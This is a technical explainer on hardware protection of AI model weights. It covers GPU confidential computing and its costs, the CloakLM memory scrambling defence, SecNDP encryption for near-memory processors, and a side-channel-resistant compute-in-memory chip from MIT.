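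The researchers tested one GPU at a time because their system didn't support confidential computing across several. The H100 they used had 80 GB of memory. A model too large to fit on one H100 has to be split across GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. For servers with eight Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA offers a mode that protects the PCIe links but leaves NVLink unencrypted to save time. Blackwell can encrypt NVLink across up to eight GPUs.

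### Are the weights encrypted inside HBM?

The H100 does not encrypt model weights in its memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs code and data in plaintext there to work on them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, also lists the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as unencrypted. The weights therefore depend on the firewall for protection against software and on the chip package for protection against physical probes.

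Published claims conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory, and none is well supported. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 introduces HBM encryption, but they cite no source and did not test a B100. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they took the security as given and measured only speed. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write that confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell controls access to HBM without encrypting its contents. They cite Gu and colleagues, who tested only the H100, a Hopper GPU.

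There are two hints that Blackwell does not encrypt HBM. First, NVIDIA's article on Blackwell's security mentions NVLink encryption but says nothing about HBM, although memory encryption would be an obvious feature to advertise. Second, when Asad and Grunseid ran a 120-billion-weight model on one B200, it drew 712 watts with confidential computing on and 728 watts with it off. Decrypting all the traffic from HBM should have increased the power draw. But the GPU also ran about 2% slower with confidential computing on, and efficient decryption circuits might use only a few watts or run in both modes. The question remains unresolved, and the cautious assumption is that the weights are in plaintext.

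It is also unclear whether Vera Rubin encrypts data stored in GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states" across a rack of 72 GPUs, but "protection" could equally mean access control or encryption. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, but this covers data moving between chips and doesn't establish whether data is encrypted in memory.

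Encrypting HBM would mainly protect against someone physically reading the memory, and would do little against a flaw in the firewall or a compromised virtual machine.

Physically reading data from HBM is much harder than reading it from the plug-in memory modules that the TEE.fail researchers probed. HBM has no socket, and its connections to the processor are short, densely packed and buried under several protective layers inside the package. An attacker has to open the package, which Gu and colleagues point out is likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from the threats it promises to resist. That seems reasonable if the attacker is a dishonest technician, but less so if it is a well-funded state that can buy many GPUs to practise on. An attacker who succeeded on an H100 could read the weights directly, because data in its HBM is not encrypted.

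Speed is the main obstacle to encrypting HBM. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for large encrypted transfers between the main processor and a B200. The B200's HBM delivers about 8 TB/s, 800 times as much. The encrypted link is slow because only one processor core at a time does the encryption for each GPU, and a core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. Matching HBM would take 576 cores. A practical design would instead have decryption circuits in the GPU's memory controllers. Rubin's memory runs at 22 TB/s, so it would need almost three times as much decryption capacity as the B200's.

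Encryption slows processing even at the lower speeds of a server's main memory. Chrapek and colleagues found that running Llama 2 models under TDX on one processor reduced throughput by about 5 to 10%, and they identified memory encryption as a major cause. They expected HBM encryption to add noticeable overhead too.

The slow link matters little after the weights have been loaded. At 10 GB/s, a 70 GB model loads in 7 seconds. In another test, Asad and Grunseid measured only 3.5 GB/s with encryption and 51.6 GB/s without it, at which the same model would load in 20 seconds and 1.4 seconds respectively. If the model didn't fit in HBM and all the weights had to cross the link for every pass, the GPU could run only one pass every 7 seconds at 10 GB/s. The operator should therefore keep all the weights on the GPU.

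### What protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on a server with eight B200s, with the same disks and models, and changed only whether confidential computing was on. Both work at Confidential.ai, a company whose name suggests that it benefits if the cost looks low. They did publish the unflattering results too:

| Work on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, improved software | under 1% |
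| Mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% |
| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

On a single GPU, much of the cost comes from sending commands. The main processor starts hundreds of small programs on the GPU for every step, a step being one new token for each user. Submitting one of them took 3.45 microseconds without confidential computing and 15.7 with it, because the command goes through an encrypted channel. The extra time is therefore roughly:

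*extra time per step* = *number of submissions* × 12 microseconds

In vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, a 9-billion-weight model needed about 185 submissions per step. The formula gives an increase of 2.2 milliseconds per step. With eight users, the measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, or about 50%. Steps take longer with more users, so the same 2.28 milliseconds would be a smaller percentage increase.

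The formula can underestimate the extra time. In an artificial test with 181 submissions per step, the extra time was 3.7 milliseconds rather than the predicted 2.2, and with all eight GPUs in confidential mode, the extra time per submission rose to about 31 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds per submission a lower bound.

A program can reduce the slowdown by sending fewer commands. It can record a sequence of commands as a CUDA graph and start them all with one submission. In the artificial test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

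The losses of 34 to 39% instead come from the GPU standing idle. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer, and the standard software waits for it to finish before giving the GPU more work. Moving the copying to a separate worker avoids this delay. With this and other changes, a 72-billion-weight model ran at almost the same speed in both modes with up to 32 simultaneous users, although some combinations of long questions and long answers still ran up to 6.5% slower. These changes were not yet standard in the main serving programs, so an operator who simply switches on confidential computing may well see the larger losses.

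Encrypting NVLink slows systems with several GPUs, and software can reduce this slowdown but not remove it. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the user's question and relatively little while writing the answer. On eight GPUs, throughput fell by 14.4% for 256-token answers and, in repeated tests, by about 3% for 2,048-token answers. Splitting the same model across four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the total speed, because fewer GPUs had to exchange results. Training slows down more because it requires constant exchanges.

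NVIDIA's own tests on the B300 gave similar results for a 397-billion-weight model. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, and only two of the fourteen configurations reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. Even a 7.5% loss is small if it protects a valuable model. Whether the protection works seems more important than the lost throughput, but none of these tests examined that.

### Protection that blocks inspection

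Engineers normally use a profiler to see which programs a GPU runs and how long each one takes. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's profiler disables its GPU tracing, and the usual timers become unreliable. Asad and Grunseid found that these timers can report a negative duration. NVIDIA did this on purpose, because detailed timings are a side channel.

The restriction also applies to the developer's own software inside the virtual machine. Programs that time several versions of a calculation and choose the fastest can pick a slow one unless their programmers switch them to another GPU clock that still works. To time individual submissions, Asad and Grunseid had to put the GPU into a debug mode, which slowed it further.

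The restriction also hinders auditors. A record of which programs ran, in what order and for how long could help show whether a GPU was running a model of the declared size, or was training when it should only have been answering questions. Confidential mode removes this record, and the firewall hides most of the registers that the data centre's operator could otherwise read. An auditor can still trace activity on the main processor if the developer gives access to the virtual machine, and can measure total speed and power from outside, but these methods provide much less detail.

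Some of the leaks that Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to close would be useful to the same auditor. The unencrypted information around commands lets an outsider follow the GPU's activity without seeing any weights. If NVIDIA encrypts it, as they recommend, both thieves and inspectors will lose a source of information. Attestation would still give inspectors some information, but it describes the GPU's state when the report was made rather than the work the GPU did afterwards.

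### Scrambling the memory layout

Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology propose CloakLM, a software defence for weights that are stored unencrypted in GPU memory. Serving programs usually place weights in long continuous stretches, in the order the model uses them, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM removes this order without using encryption.

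CloakLM loads the layers in random order, so the order of transfers doesn't match the structure of the model. It also scatters the weights across physical memory in 2 MB pages. The GPU already keeps a table that translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations, so CloakLM can move the pages and update the table without changing the model's calculations. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the share of address ranges occupying contiguous physical memory fell from 91% to 2%. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying memory through it.

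Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against two known attacks, using NVIDIA's L40S cards. In the first, an attacker with a modified driver copied the GPU's memory over PCIe, grouped neighbouring pages together and tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, the attack recovered up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it could not recover even a 64 MB model in the same time, because the model's 32 pages can be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways.

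In the second, an attacker listened to the PCIe link. The researchers lacked the equipment to do this, so they simulated it from recorded transfers. The target was a small image-type network that sorted inputs into two classes, not a language model. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing.

The scrambling had no measurable effect on the model's speed once it was running. One shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and repeating it every 1,500 steps left overall performance stable. The extra PCIe traffic lengthened loading by 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-weight model and 35.5 seconds for a 30-billion-weight model. It also increased the time to copy 48 GB of memory from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, though this delay would hardly stop an attacker who had time to wait.

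The page test is better evidence about blind guessing than about theft in general. Each page still holds about a million 16-bit weights in their original order, and an attacker could look for statistical patterns that show which pages belong together. If the developer had adapted a public model, the attacker might match each page to the corresponding part of the public version, much as attackers have done to defeat the disguised weights in some phone designs.

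Jain and colleagues say CloakLM is meant to make theft harder rather than guarantee secrecy, and they expect that determined attackers may find ways around it. CloakLM also depends on the server's operating system, hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) and firmware all being trustworthy, because anyone who can read the address table can put the pages back in order. A cloud operator usually controls the hypervisor, so CloakLM gives a developer little protection against the operator, whom confidential computing is meant to exclude.

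Confidential computing should already stop both tested attacks, since it encrypts the PCIe link and blocks outside access to the protected memory. CloakLM is therefore most useful on GPUs that lack confidential computing or have it switched off. Jain and colleagues argue that many operators leave it off because it increases response times by about 10 to 20%, but the newer Blackwell results weaken that argument. Where confidential computing is on, CloakLM could still hinder someone who opened the package and read HBM directly, though nobody has tested it against that attack.

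## Weights in memory chips that compute: encryption with near-memory processors

GPUs with confidential computing keep the weights behind a firewall, but the processor still has to fetch nearly all of them from HBM on every forward pass. Near-memory chips avoid this transfer by multiplying where the weights are stored. This complicates encryption, because a memory chip cannot usefully multiply by weights it holds only in encrypted form.

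### Samsung's and SK hynix's chips

A DRAM chip divides its cells into banks, each of which can fetch data on its own, but the connection to the outside is too narrow to carry data from all the banks at once. Samsung's HBM-PIM (PIM stands for processing-in-memory), presented in 2021, puts small arithmetic units next to the banks so that many banks can feed a calculation at the same time. TechInsights' *Samsung Demos In-Memory Processing* describes a stack of eight DRAM chips in which Samsung replaced the bottom four with new ones. Each new chip has 32 arithmetic units, each between two banks.

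The units run at 300 MHz, calculate with 16-bit floating-point numbers and respond to ordinary memory commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's New HBM2 Memory Has 1.2 TFLOPS of Embedded Processing Power*. *Memory Coupled Compute* (2022), an ATPESC lecture on supercomputing, explains that each unit handles 16 numbers at a time. The 128 units in a stack perform about 1.2 trillion operations a second, counting one multiplication and one addition for each number. An H100 performs about 800 times as many, but the units only have to process data as fast as the memory banks beside them supply it.

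SK hynix's AiM (Accelerator-in-Memory) uses GDDR6, a type of memory used in graphics cards. SK hynix (2023) says it multiplies a matrix by a vector in all memory banks at once. The company has demonstrated four AiM cards in a server with two H100s, but a 2026 release carried by Design & Reuse still calls the card a prototype.

HBM-PIM didn't become a commercial product either. Samsung tested it and then moved the idea to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and tablets, as SBS News' *삼성전자, '연산도 하는 메모리' 첫 공개…온디바이스 겨냥* (2026) reports. In Samsung's test with Llama 3.1 8B, the new LPDDR5X-PIM raised output from 27 to 81.3 tokens a second. TrendForce's *Samsung's 4nm GAIA Could Mark First PIM Commercialization in AI PCs* (2026) says a PC chip that uses this memory could enter mass production as early as 2027. SK hynix is focusing on better packaging for ordinary HBM, according to Korea JoongAng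 Daily's *Samsung bets on PIM while SK hynix keeps eye on HBM* (2026).

According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), LPDDR5X-PIM switches from its ordinary mode to PIM mode to multiply. The processor writes the input vector into small registers beside each bank, and each bank multiplies its own weights by the input and adds up the products.

### Why ordinary encryption gets in the way

With ordinary memory encryption, only the processor has the key. If the arithmetic units in the memory multiplied the encrypted weights by the input, the result would be nonsense. Ghinani, Zhang and Sadredini point out in *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* that a near-memory design therefore has to send unencrypted data off the processor chip, where an attacker can reach it.

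How much this conflict matters depends on where the memory is. HBM-PIM sits in the processor's package, where the H100 already keeps its weights in plaintext, so adding arithmetic units to the stack would expose little more. LPDDR, the memory used in phones, and ordinary server modules are easier to attack, so Samsung's move from HBM to LPDDR has made the conflict worse.

With near-memory computing, the weights cross the bus only once, when the machine loads the model. After that, the bus carries only inputs and results, but someone who recorded enough of them could calculate the weights. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each output number depends on 4,096 unknown weights, so 4,096 independent input vectors and their results give enough equations to solve for them. An attacker might not need to calculate the weights at all, because a PIM chip in its ordinary mode can be read like any other memory.

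A designer can either put the key in the memory chip or store the weights in an encrypted form that the memory can still compute with. Fully homomorphic encryption allows almost any calculation on encrypted data, but Xiong, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *SecNDP*, put its slowdown at 10,000 times or more, which would wipe out any gain from near-memory computing. Their scheme is much faster because it only has to support addition and multiplication by known inputs.

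### Multiplying weights that the memory cannot read

SecNDP adapts counter-mode encryption. Combining each weight with its random-looking pad by XOR would ruin it for arithmetic, so SecNDP subtracts the pad instead:

*stored value* = *weight* − *pad*

The subtraction is modular, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 16, every result is between 0 and 15, and −4 becomes 12. To someone without the pad, a stored 12 could stand for any weight.

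Suppose the weights are 3 and 5, and the pads are 7 and 12. The memory then holds 3 − 7 = 12 and 5 − 12 = 9. When the input (2, 1) arrives, the memory multiplies its stored values by it and adds the products. Meanwhile, the processor generates the pads again from its key and does the same calculation with them. It then adds the two results:

| | First number | Second number | Sum with input (2, 1), modulo 16 |
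|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, in the memory | 12 | 9 | 24 + 9 = 33 → 1 |
| Pads, in the processor | 7 | 12 | 14 + 12 = 26 → 10 |
| Both results added | | | 1 + 10 = 11 |

Using the weights directly gives the same answer, 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. This works for any number of weights because each stored value and its pad add up to the weight, so multiplying both by the same input and adding the results gives the weight times the input. The memory sent back one number instead of two, and the saving is larger when each sum has thousands of weights.

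The processor doesn't have to store the pads, and the weights can share one version number, as in MGX. The developer can quickly withdraw a model without wiping the memory by making the processor erase its key, which leaves the stored values useless.

### Catching false results

A faulty or malicious memory chip could return the wrong sum. The usual codes for detecting changed data don't help, because the processor never receives the individual values that went into the sum. SecNDP therefore uses a checksum that stays valid when it goes through the same arithmetic as the weights.

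In a much simplified version, the processor picks a secret number, say 10, and multiplies each weight by it modulo 101 to get a checksum. The weights 3 and 5 have checksums 30 and 50. For the input (2, 1), the result is 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, and the same calculation on the checksums gives 2 × 30 + 50 = 110, which is 9 modulo 101. The processor multiplies the result, 11, by the secret number and also gets 9, so the result passes. If the memory had changed the result to 12, the processor would have got 19 and raised an alarm.

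The real scheme calculates one checksum for a whole row of numbers, using successive powers of the secret number and the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1. It also hides the checksums with pads, so that they don't reveal the secret number to the memory. For rows of 1,024 numbers, Xiong and colleagues calculate that a processor could answer 2⁵³ queries, about 9 quadrillion, before it needed a new key. The chance that an attacker had passed off a false result by then would still be below one in 2⁶⁴.

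Like GuardNN's signed hashes, this check could give an auditor evidence about a particular calculation. But only the processor holds the secret number, so the auditor would have to rely on the processor to report the result accurately.

### Speed in simulation

Xiong and colleagues simulated eight near-memory units on server memory. One task came from recommendation models, which look up dozens of rows in a large table and add them together. The other added up gene measurements from 10,000 patients in a medical database. For comparison, they ran the same tasks on a real Intel server with SGX:

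| System | Recommendation models | Medical data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, no protection | 1 | 1 |
| Near-memory computing, no protection | 2.5–4.4 times as fast | 7.5 times as fast |
| SecNDP with checksums | 2.4–4.3 times as fast | 7.5 times as fast |
| Intel SGX, ordinary memory | 0.6 times as fast (two smaller models only) | 0.6 times as fast |

SecNDP reduced memory energy by 18% without checksums and 8% with them, compared with unprotected ordinary memory. The medical task gained more than the recommendation models, partly because it read data in a regular order, which kept all eight units equally busy. Multiplying by a matrix of weights is similarly regular, so a language model should gain as well if the processor can keep up.

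Checksums can add a lot of overhead when rows are short. Each takes 16 bytes, and when Xiong and colleagues shrank the table's 32-number rows to one byte per number, keeping the checksums in a separate part of memory reduced speed by about 40%. A language model's rows are much longer, and a checksum adds only 0.4% to the size of a row of 4,096 one-byte weights.

### What SecNDP doesn't save

The processor performs the same multiplications on the pads that it would otherwise perform on the weights. SecNDP therefore reduces data movement but not the processor's arithmetic, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. This is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for memory, but the processor also has to generate pads as fast as the memory reads stored values internally. In the simulation, keeping up with eight units at full speed took ten AES circuits. Keeping up with HBM-PIM's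 internal bandwidth, which Patel and Singh report as 4.92 TB/s, would take about 350 of the same circuits, four times as many as ordinary encryption of its external connection would need. Scaled up from the paper's estimate, they would occupy about 57 square millimetres on the old manufacturing process it assumes, and considerably less on a modern one.

The limited range of the numbers is probably a bigger obstacle. In the example, the result of 11 is below 16, but an input of (3, 2) should give 19 and would wrap around to 3. The checksum can detect this error but not correct it. The product of two 8-bit numbers can need 16 bits, and the sum of 4,096 such products can need 28. A developer would therefore have to store each 8-bit weight in a wider format, perhaps 32 bits, which would increase a 70 GB model to 280 GB. HBM-PIM has four times as much bandwidth internally as externally, so reading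 four times as much data would cancel that advantage.

HBM-PIM's units also work in floating point, which rounds results, so the pads no longer cancel exactly. SecNDP needs integers or fixed-point numbers. Converting a recommendation model to 8-bit numbers worsened its error measure by at most 0.07% in the researchers' tests. But their claim that SecNDP needs no changes to the memory hardware holds only for chips with suitable integer arithmetic. LPDDR5X-PIM supports integers, so it may be a better candidate.

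A language model also includes steps that are not sums of products, such as the functions applied between layers. These have to run in the protected processor, so the data must return there after each multiplication. Ghinani and colleagues extend the approach to such steps with garbled circuits, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute a function without revealing their inputs to each other. Choudhari, van Rissenbeck and Rossow (2026) object in *Memclave* that this requires extra communication and conversions between the two methods, and leaves the results of those steps unchecked.

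### Visible inputs can give away hidden weights

SecNDP sends the input vector to the memory in readable form. In a language model, that vector comes from the user's question, so anyone watching the bus could learn something about the conversation.

Using SecNDP for one layer after another could also expose the weights. The processor keeps each layer's result secret, but then applies a known function to it and sends the outcome to the memory as the next layer's input. If the function is reversible, an observer can work backwards to the secret result, pair it with the input that produced it, and solve for the weights just as with unprotected memory. About 4,096 tokens could be enough for a layer with 4,096 inputs. SecNDP's security proof covers the stored values and doesn't rule out this attack. The recommendation test avoids the problem because only the table lookup runs in the memory, and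 the processor runs all the later layers itself. To prevent the attack when using SecNDP for successive layers, a developer would need to hide the inputs too.

Slalom, an earlier system that runs part of a neural network on an untrusted GPU, hides the user's inputs from the GPU. The trusted processor adds random noise *r* to the input *x* and sends the GPU only the sum. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W* and returns *Wx* + *Wr*, and the trusted processor subtracts *Wr* to get *Wx*. But the GPU needs readable weights to do this, so Slalom doesn't stop the machine's operator from copying the model.

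Slalom's processor can compute *Wr* before any input arrives, because the noise doesn't depend on the input. SecNDP's processor can't do this, because it has to multiply the pads by the actual input. Xiong and colleagues argue that Slalom only moves the computation to an earlier time, and that the processor also has to store the results. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that preparing a small supply of noise and reusing it weakens such schemes.

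### Putting the key in the memory

If the memory chip had the key, it could decrypt each weight next to the arithmetic units. The weights could stay in their usual format, the units could use floating point, and the processor wouldn't have to repeat the arithmetic. An encrypted connection could also protect the inputs. *PIM-Enclave* (2021) proposes such a design, with encryption circuits and access control inside the DRAM. Choudhari and colleagues note that neither PIM-Enclave nor a related design, SE-PIM, has been built as working hardware.

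Xiong and colleagues considered and rejected this approach. The developer would have to trust the memory's manufacturer as well as the processor's, the two chips would need a protocol for exchanging keys, and every security circuit in the memory would give attackers another possible target. Space is also a problem. Samsung had to remove some of HBM-PIM's memory banks to make room for the arithmetic units, and decryption circuits fast enough to keep up with the remaining banks would need additional room.

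Memclave runs the encryption in software on the memory's own processors, so it needs no special circuits. Choudhari and colleagues built it on modules from UPMEM, a company whose server memory contains small programmable cores. Normally, the server's operating system can load any program onto these cores and read their working memory. Memclave starts a small trusted hypervisor that permanently removes this control. A security chip in the server, the TPM, attests that the right hypervisor is running. A loader on each core then establishes a key with the customer and accepts only programs it can authenticate. The design is meant to keep data readable only in the small memories inside the cores and encrypted in the module's main DRAM.

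Loading a program securely was a one-time step that took about 100 milliseconds. After that, at realistic sizes, a simple neural network took at most 1.5 times as long as it did without protection. These delays are modest, but Memclave's threat model excludes attacks on the memory bus and other invasive physical attacks. Memclave also cannot prove that a module is genuine, because the modules have no root of trust. It would help a developer against a hacked operating system, but not against an operator who swapped in a counterfeit module.

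The missing root of trust is a problem for auditors too. Once the weights are loaded, a near-memory design no longer sends them through the processor. To hash them again, the auditor must either read them all back over the slow outside connection or let the memory's own cores compute the hash. Using the memory's cores is much faster, but a counterfeit module could return the expected value.

Choudhari and colleagues write that commercial PIM chips lack encryption circuits, secure key storage and attestation, and no commercial product seems to offer these yet. Standards such as TDISP extend a TEE to an attached device, but they work over PCIe and CXL, a related type of connection, and current PIM modules plug into ordinary memory slots. SK hynix and Marvell are developing a near-memory module that connects over CXL, so it could in principle use these standards.

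For phones, Samsung hopes that JEDEC, the memory standards body, will produce an initial LPDDR6-PIM specification in 2026. The specification would be a good opportunity to define key storage and attestation, because processors and memory from different manufacturers have to work together. SBS News mentions compatibility and software tools in its report on Samsung's plans, but not encryption.

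## Weights in on-chip SRAM: a protected compute-in-memory chip from MIT

Near-memory designs move arithmetic out to the memory chips, where an attacker can reach it more easily. Groq and Cerebras instead put the memory on the processor chip, as SRAM. Once loaded, the weights no longer cross a memory bus, so a probe like the one built for TEE.fail could not record them while the model runs.

### What is still exposed

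SRAM loses its contents without power, so the machine must reload the weights at every start, usually through the server's main processor and memory. An operator who can copy them there doesn't need to attack the SRAM. Keeping weights in SRAM doesn't encrypt them during loading or produce an attestation report. The chip's maker has to add those features separately, and a developer would want both before sending weights to a customer's server.

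Links between chips are exposed too. If 576 Groq chips share a model with 70 billion weights, each holds about 120 million of them and passes intermediate results to its neighbours. A chip that multiplies by part of a matrix and sends out the raw sums has the same weakness as a near-memory chip, because someone who records the traffic can solve for the weights. This is harder if each chip runs several complete layers, because the functions between the layers make the equations more complicated. Cerebras avoids many of these links by using a whole wafer, but the wafer's 44 GB of memory can hold 70 billion weights only at about 5 bits each or fewer. Groq and Cerebras both later added external DRAM, and any weights stored there must again cross a bus.

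The SRAM itself isn't completely safe either. Lee and colleagues describe an attack that resembles chilling DRAM. SRAM often has a separate power supply from the rest of the processor, and attackers have used this to make it retain its data. In another attack, a secret left a lasting imprint on the cells that stored it. Weights could be vulnerable to this because they stay unchanged in the same cells for as long as the model is loaded. Researchers have shown both attacks only on general-purpose processors, but Lee and colleagues think the attacks could also work on AI chips.

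Attackers can also still measure the chip's power use, and they don't always need physical access to do so. Some have used the machine's own power-monitoring software.

### Multiplying inside the SRAM array

Ordinary SRAM accelerators still read each weight out of the memory and carry it a short distance to an arithmetic unit. Digital compute-in-memory removes most of this distance by building logic into the array, and it gives exact results. Analog arrays, which add currents, need converters between analog and digital signals. Ashok points out in *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications* that these converters use a lot of energy, and that noise and manufacturing differences limit precision.

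*Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical design. Each unit stores 256 weights of 4 bits each and receives 256 inputs in parallel, one bit of each input at a time. A small gate beside each cell can multiply the stored bit by the input bit, because the product is 1 only if both are 1. An adder tree then adds the 256 products in pairs, adds those sums in pairs, and continues until one number is left.

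Suppose the weights are 5 and 3 and the inputs are 2 and 1, or 10 and 01 in binary. The array first applies the left-hand bits, 1 and 0, and the tree gives 5. A register doubles this to 10, because the left-hand bit is worth twice as much. Then the array applies the right-hand bits, 0 and 1, and the tree gives 3. Adding this to the 10 gives 13, the same as 2 × 5 + 1 × 3. An 8-bit input takes eight rounds.

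### Why power use reveals the weights

A digital circuit uses most of its power when its wires switch between 0 and 1. A stored weight of 15 is 1111 in binary and can send four 1s into the adder tree, while a weight of 1 can send only one. The power the tree draws therefore depends on the weights, and someone who knows the inputs can work out the weights by comparing power measurements.

Mir and colleagues recovered every weight in this way, but in a simulation of a small array with no electrical noise. They also assumed that the attacker could choose the array's inputs freely. In a complete language model, an attacker chooses only the prompt, and the model's earlier layers determine the inputs to each later array. They showed that the design leaks information about its weights, but recovering a large model from a real chip would be much harder.

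Other attacks target the model's structure instead of its weights. A chip that holds the whole model can block requests to read out the weights, which makes it a black box to its users. But *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2022) showed in simulations that an attacker could still work out the type, order and size of the layers from power traces.

Parallel calculations obscure the traces less than random noise would. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) points out that the neurons in a layer process the same input simultaneously with different weights, so their intermediate results are statistically related.

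### Splitting every bit into three

*A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues, 2024) presents a chip meant to stop these measurements. The team, from MIT and IBM, had it manufactured with 14-nanometre technology and describes it as the first compute-in-memory array protected against both side channels and bus probing. The chip is intended for small devices that may process private images or speech and keep their weights in a separate memory chip. The threat model includes one attacker who measures the processor's power or radio emissions and another who taps the wires between the processor and the memory. Both only observe, so the threat model doesn't cover someone who changes weights or uses voltage glitches to cause errors.

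To protect against power measurements, the chip splits each bit *b* into three bits, called shares:

*b* = *b*₁ ⊕ *b*₂ ⊕ *b*₃

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of the shares are 1, so a bit of 1 could, for example, be split into 1, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1. If the chip picks the split at random, any two shares reveal nothing about the original bit. The chip then calculates with the shares without recombining them, so its power use should no longer depend on the real data.

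Multiplication is the difficult part, because the circuit has to combine different shares of the weight with different shares of the input. It then needs extra registers to keep all three shares of a value from being combined, and fresh random bits to keep the results random. Each one-bit multiplication takes the equivalent of 48 simple gates, instead of the single AND gate in an ordinary circuit.

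Ashok and colleagues use XNOR instead, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal. If a bit of 1 stands for +1 and a bit of 0 for −1, XNOR is multiplication: equal signs give +1 and opposite signs give −1. It is also simple to split. The circuit XORs each share of the weight with the matching share of the input, and flips one of the three results. For example, +1 times −1 could look like this:

| | First share | Second share | Third share | Combined |
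|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result, with the first share flipped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, or −1 |

No part of this circuit receives more than one share of either number. The circuit needs no new random bits and takes 6 gate equivalents, an eighth the size of the AND version. But the chip has to convert numbers to and from the plus-and-minus format at the edge of the array. Ashok says this conversion has a negligible effect on the network's accuracy.

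The additions also must not leak data. A full adder, which adds three bits, works on shares without extra random bits, but a half adder, which adds two, needs them. The designers therefore removed every half adder. They also had to avoid giving a full adder a known zero as input, because it would then behave like a half adder and leak.

The chip needs random bits only once, whereas two earlier protected accelerators needed them on every clock cycle. But the shares in the results are only approximately as random as they should be, so confidence in the protection depends partly on measurements of the finished chip.

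### A key that the array makes itself

The external memory stores the weights encrypted with ASCON, a cipher designed for small devices, and the chip decrypts them after they arrive. The decryption circuit uses protected arithmetic too, because its power use could otherwise reveal the key.

The chip derives this key from its own SRAM, so it doesn't need a separate memory to store it. It uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny, random manufacturing differences. An SRAM cell has two halves that keep each other's state stable. The chip first writes the same fixed value to the cells so that old data can't influence the result. It then cuts and then restores the connection that keeps each cell stable, and each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on which half is stronger.

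If a cell's halves are almost equal, noise can make the cell settle on a different value each time. A single wrong bit in the key would ruin the decryption, so the chip repeats the process and takes the more common result. The chip itself has no error-correction circuit to fix any bits that are still wrong. It can make several keys from different groups of cells.

The manufacturer reads the key once, in a secure place, when it first sets up the chip, so the developer has to trust whoever handles that step. An encrypted copy of the model then works only on the chip it was made for, and a thief who copies the external memory can't run the model on another chip. A machine with 576 such chips would need 576 separately encrypted pieces of the model.

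A PUF key makes it harder for a developer to withdraw the model. The chip can regenerate the key from its physical structure whenever it starts, so a customer who keeps the encrypted file can keep running the model unless the developer adds another control. With SecNDP, by contrast, the processor can erase its key, which leaves the stored weights useless.

### The measured price

Engineers measure the efficiency of such chips in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations a second for each watt. TOPS/mm² gives the speed for each square millimetre of chip. Ashok and colleagues measured both with the protection on and off, at 80 MHz and with 4-bit weights:

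| | Unprotected | Protected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1-bit inputs | 90.2 TOPS/W | 6.94 TOPS/W | 13 times |
| Energy efficiency, 8-bit inputs | 14.4 TOPS/W | 0.89 TOPS/W | 16 times |
| Area efficiency, 1-bit inputs | 3.01 TOPS/mm² | 0.49 TOPS/mm² | 6 times |
| Area efficiency, 8-bit inputs | 0.67 TOPS/mm² | 0.061 TOPS/mm² | 11 times |

The 8-bit figures matter more for language models, which rarely work well with 1-bit inputs.

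With 1-bit inputs, the protected version of the chip performed 81.9 billion operations a second, twice the unprotected version's 41.0 billion. But the designers used about 12 times the area to reach that speed. Dividing each version's speed by its area efficiency gives about 0.167 mm² for the protected circuits and 0.014 mm² for the unprotected ones.

These losses are larger than those of the two earlier protected accelerators, which kept memory and arithmetic separate. According to Ashok and colleagues, energy efficiency fell by a factor of 5.48 in the 2022 accelerator and 1.76 in the 2023 one. Area efficiency fell by a factor of about 2.3 in both. The comparison is a little unfair to the MIT chip, because unprotected compute-in-memory is so efficient that any added circuit causes a large relative loss.

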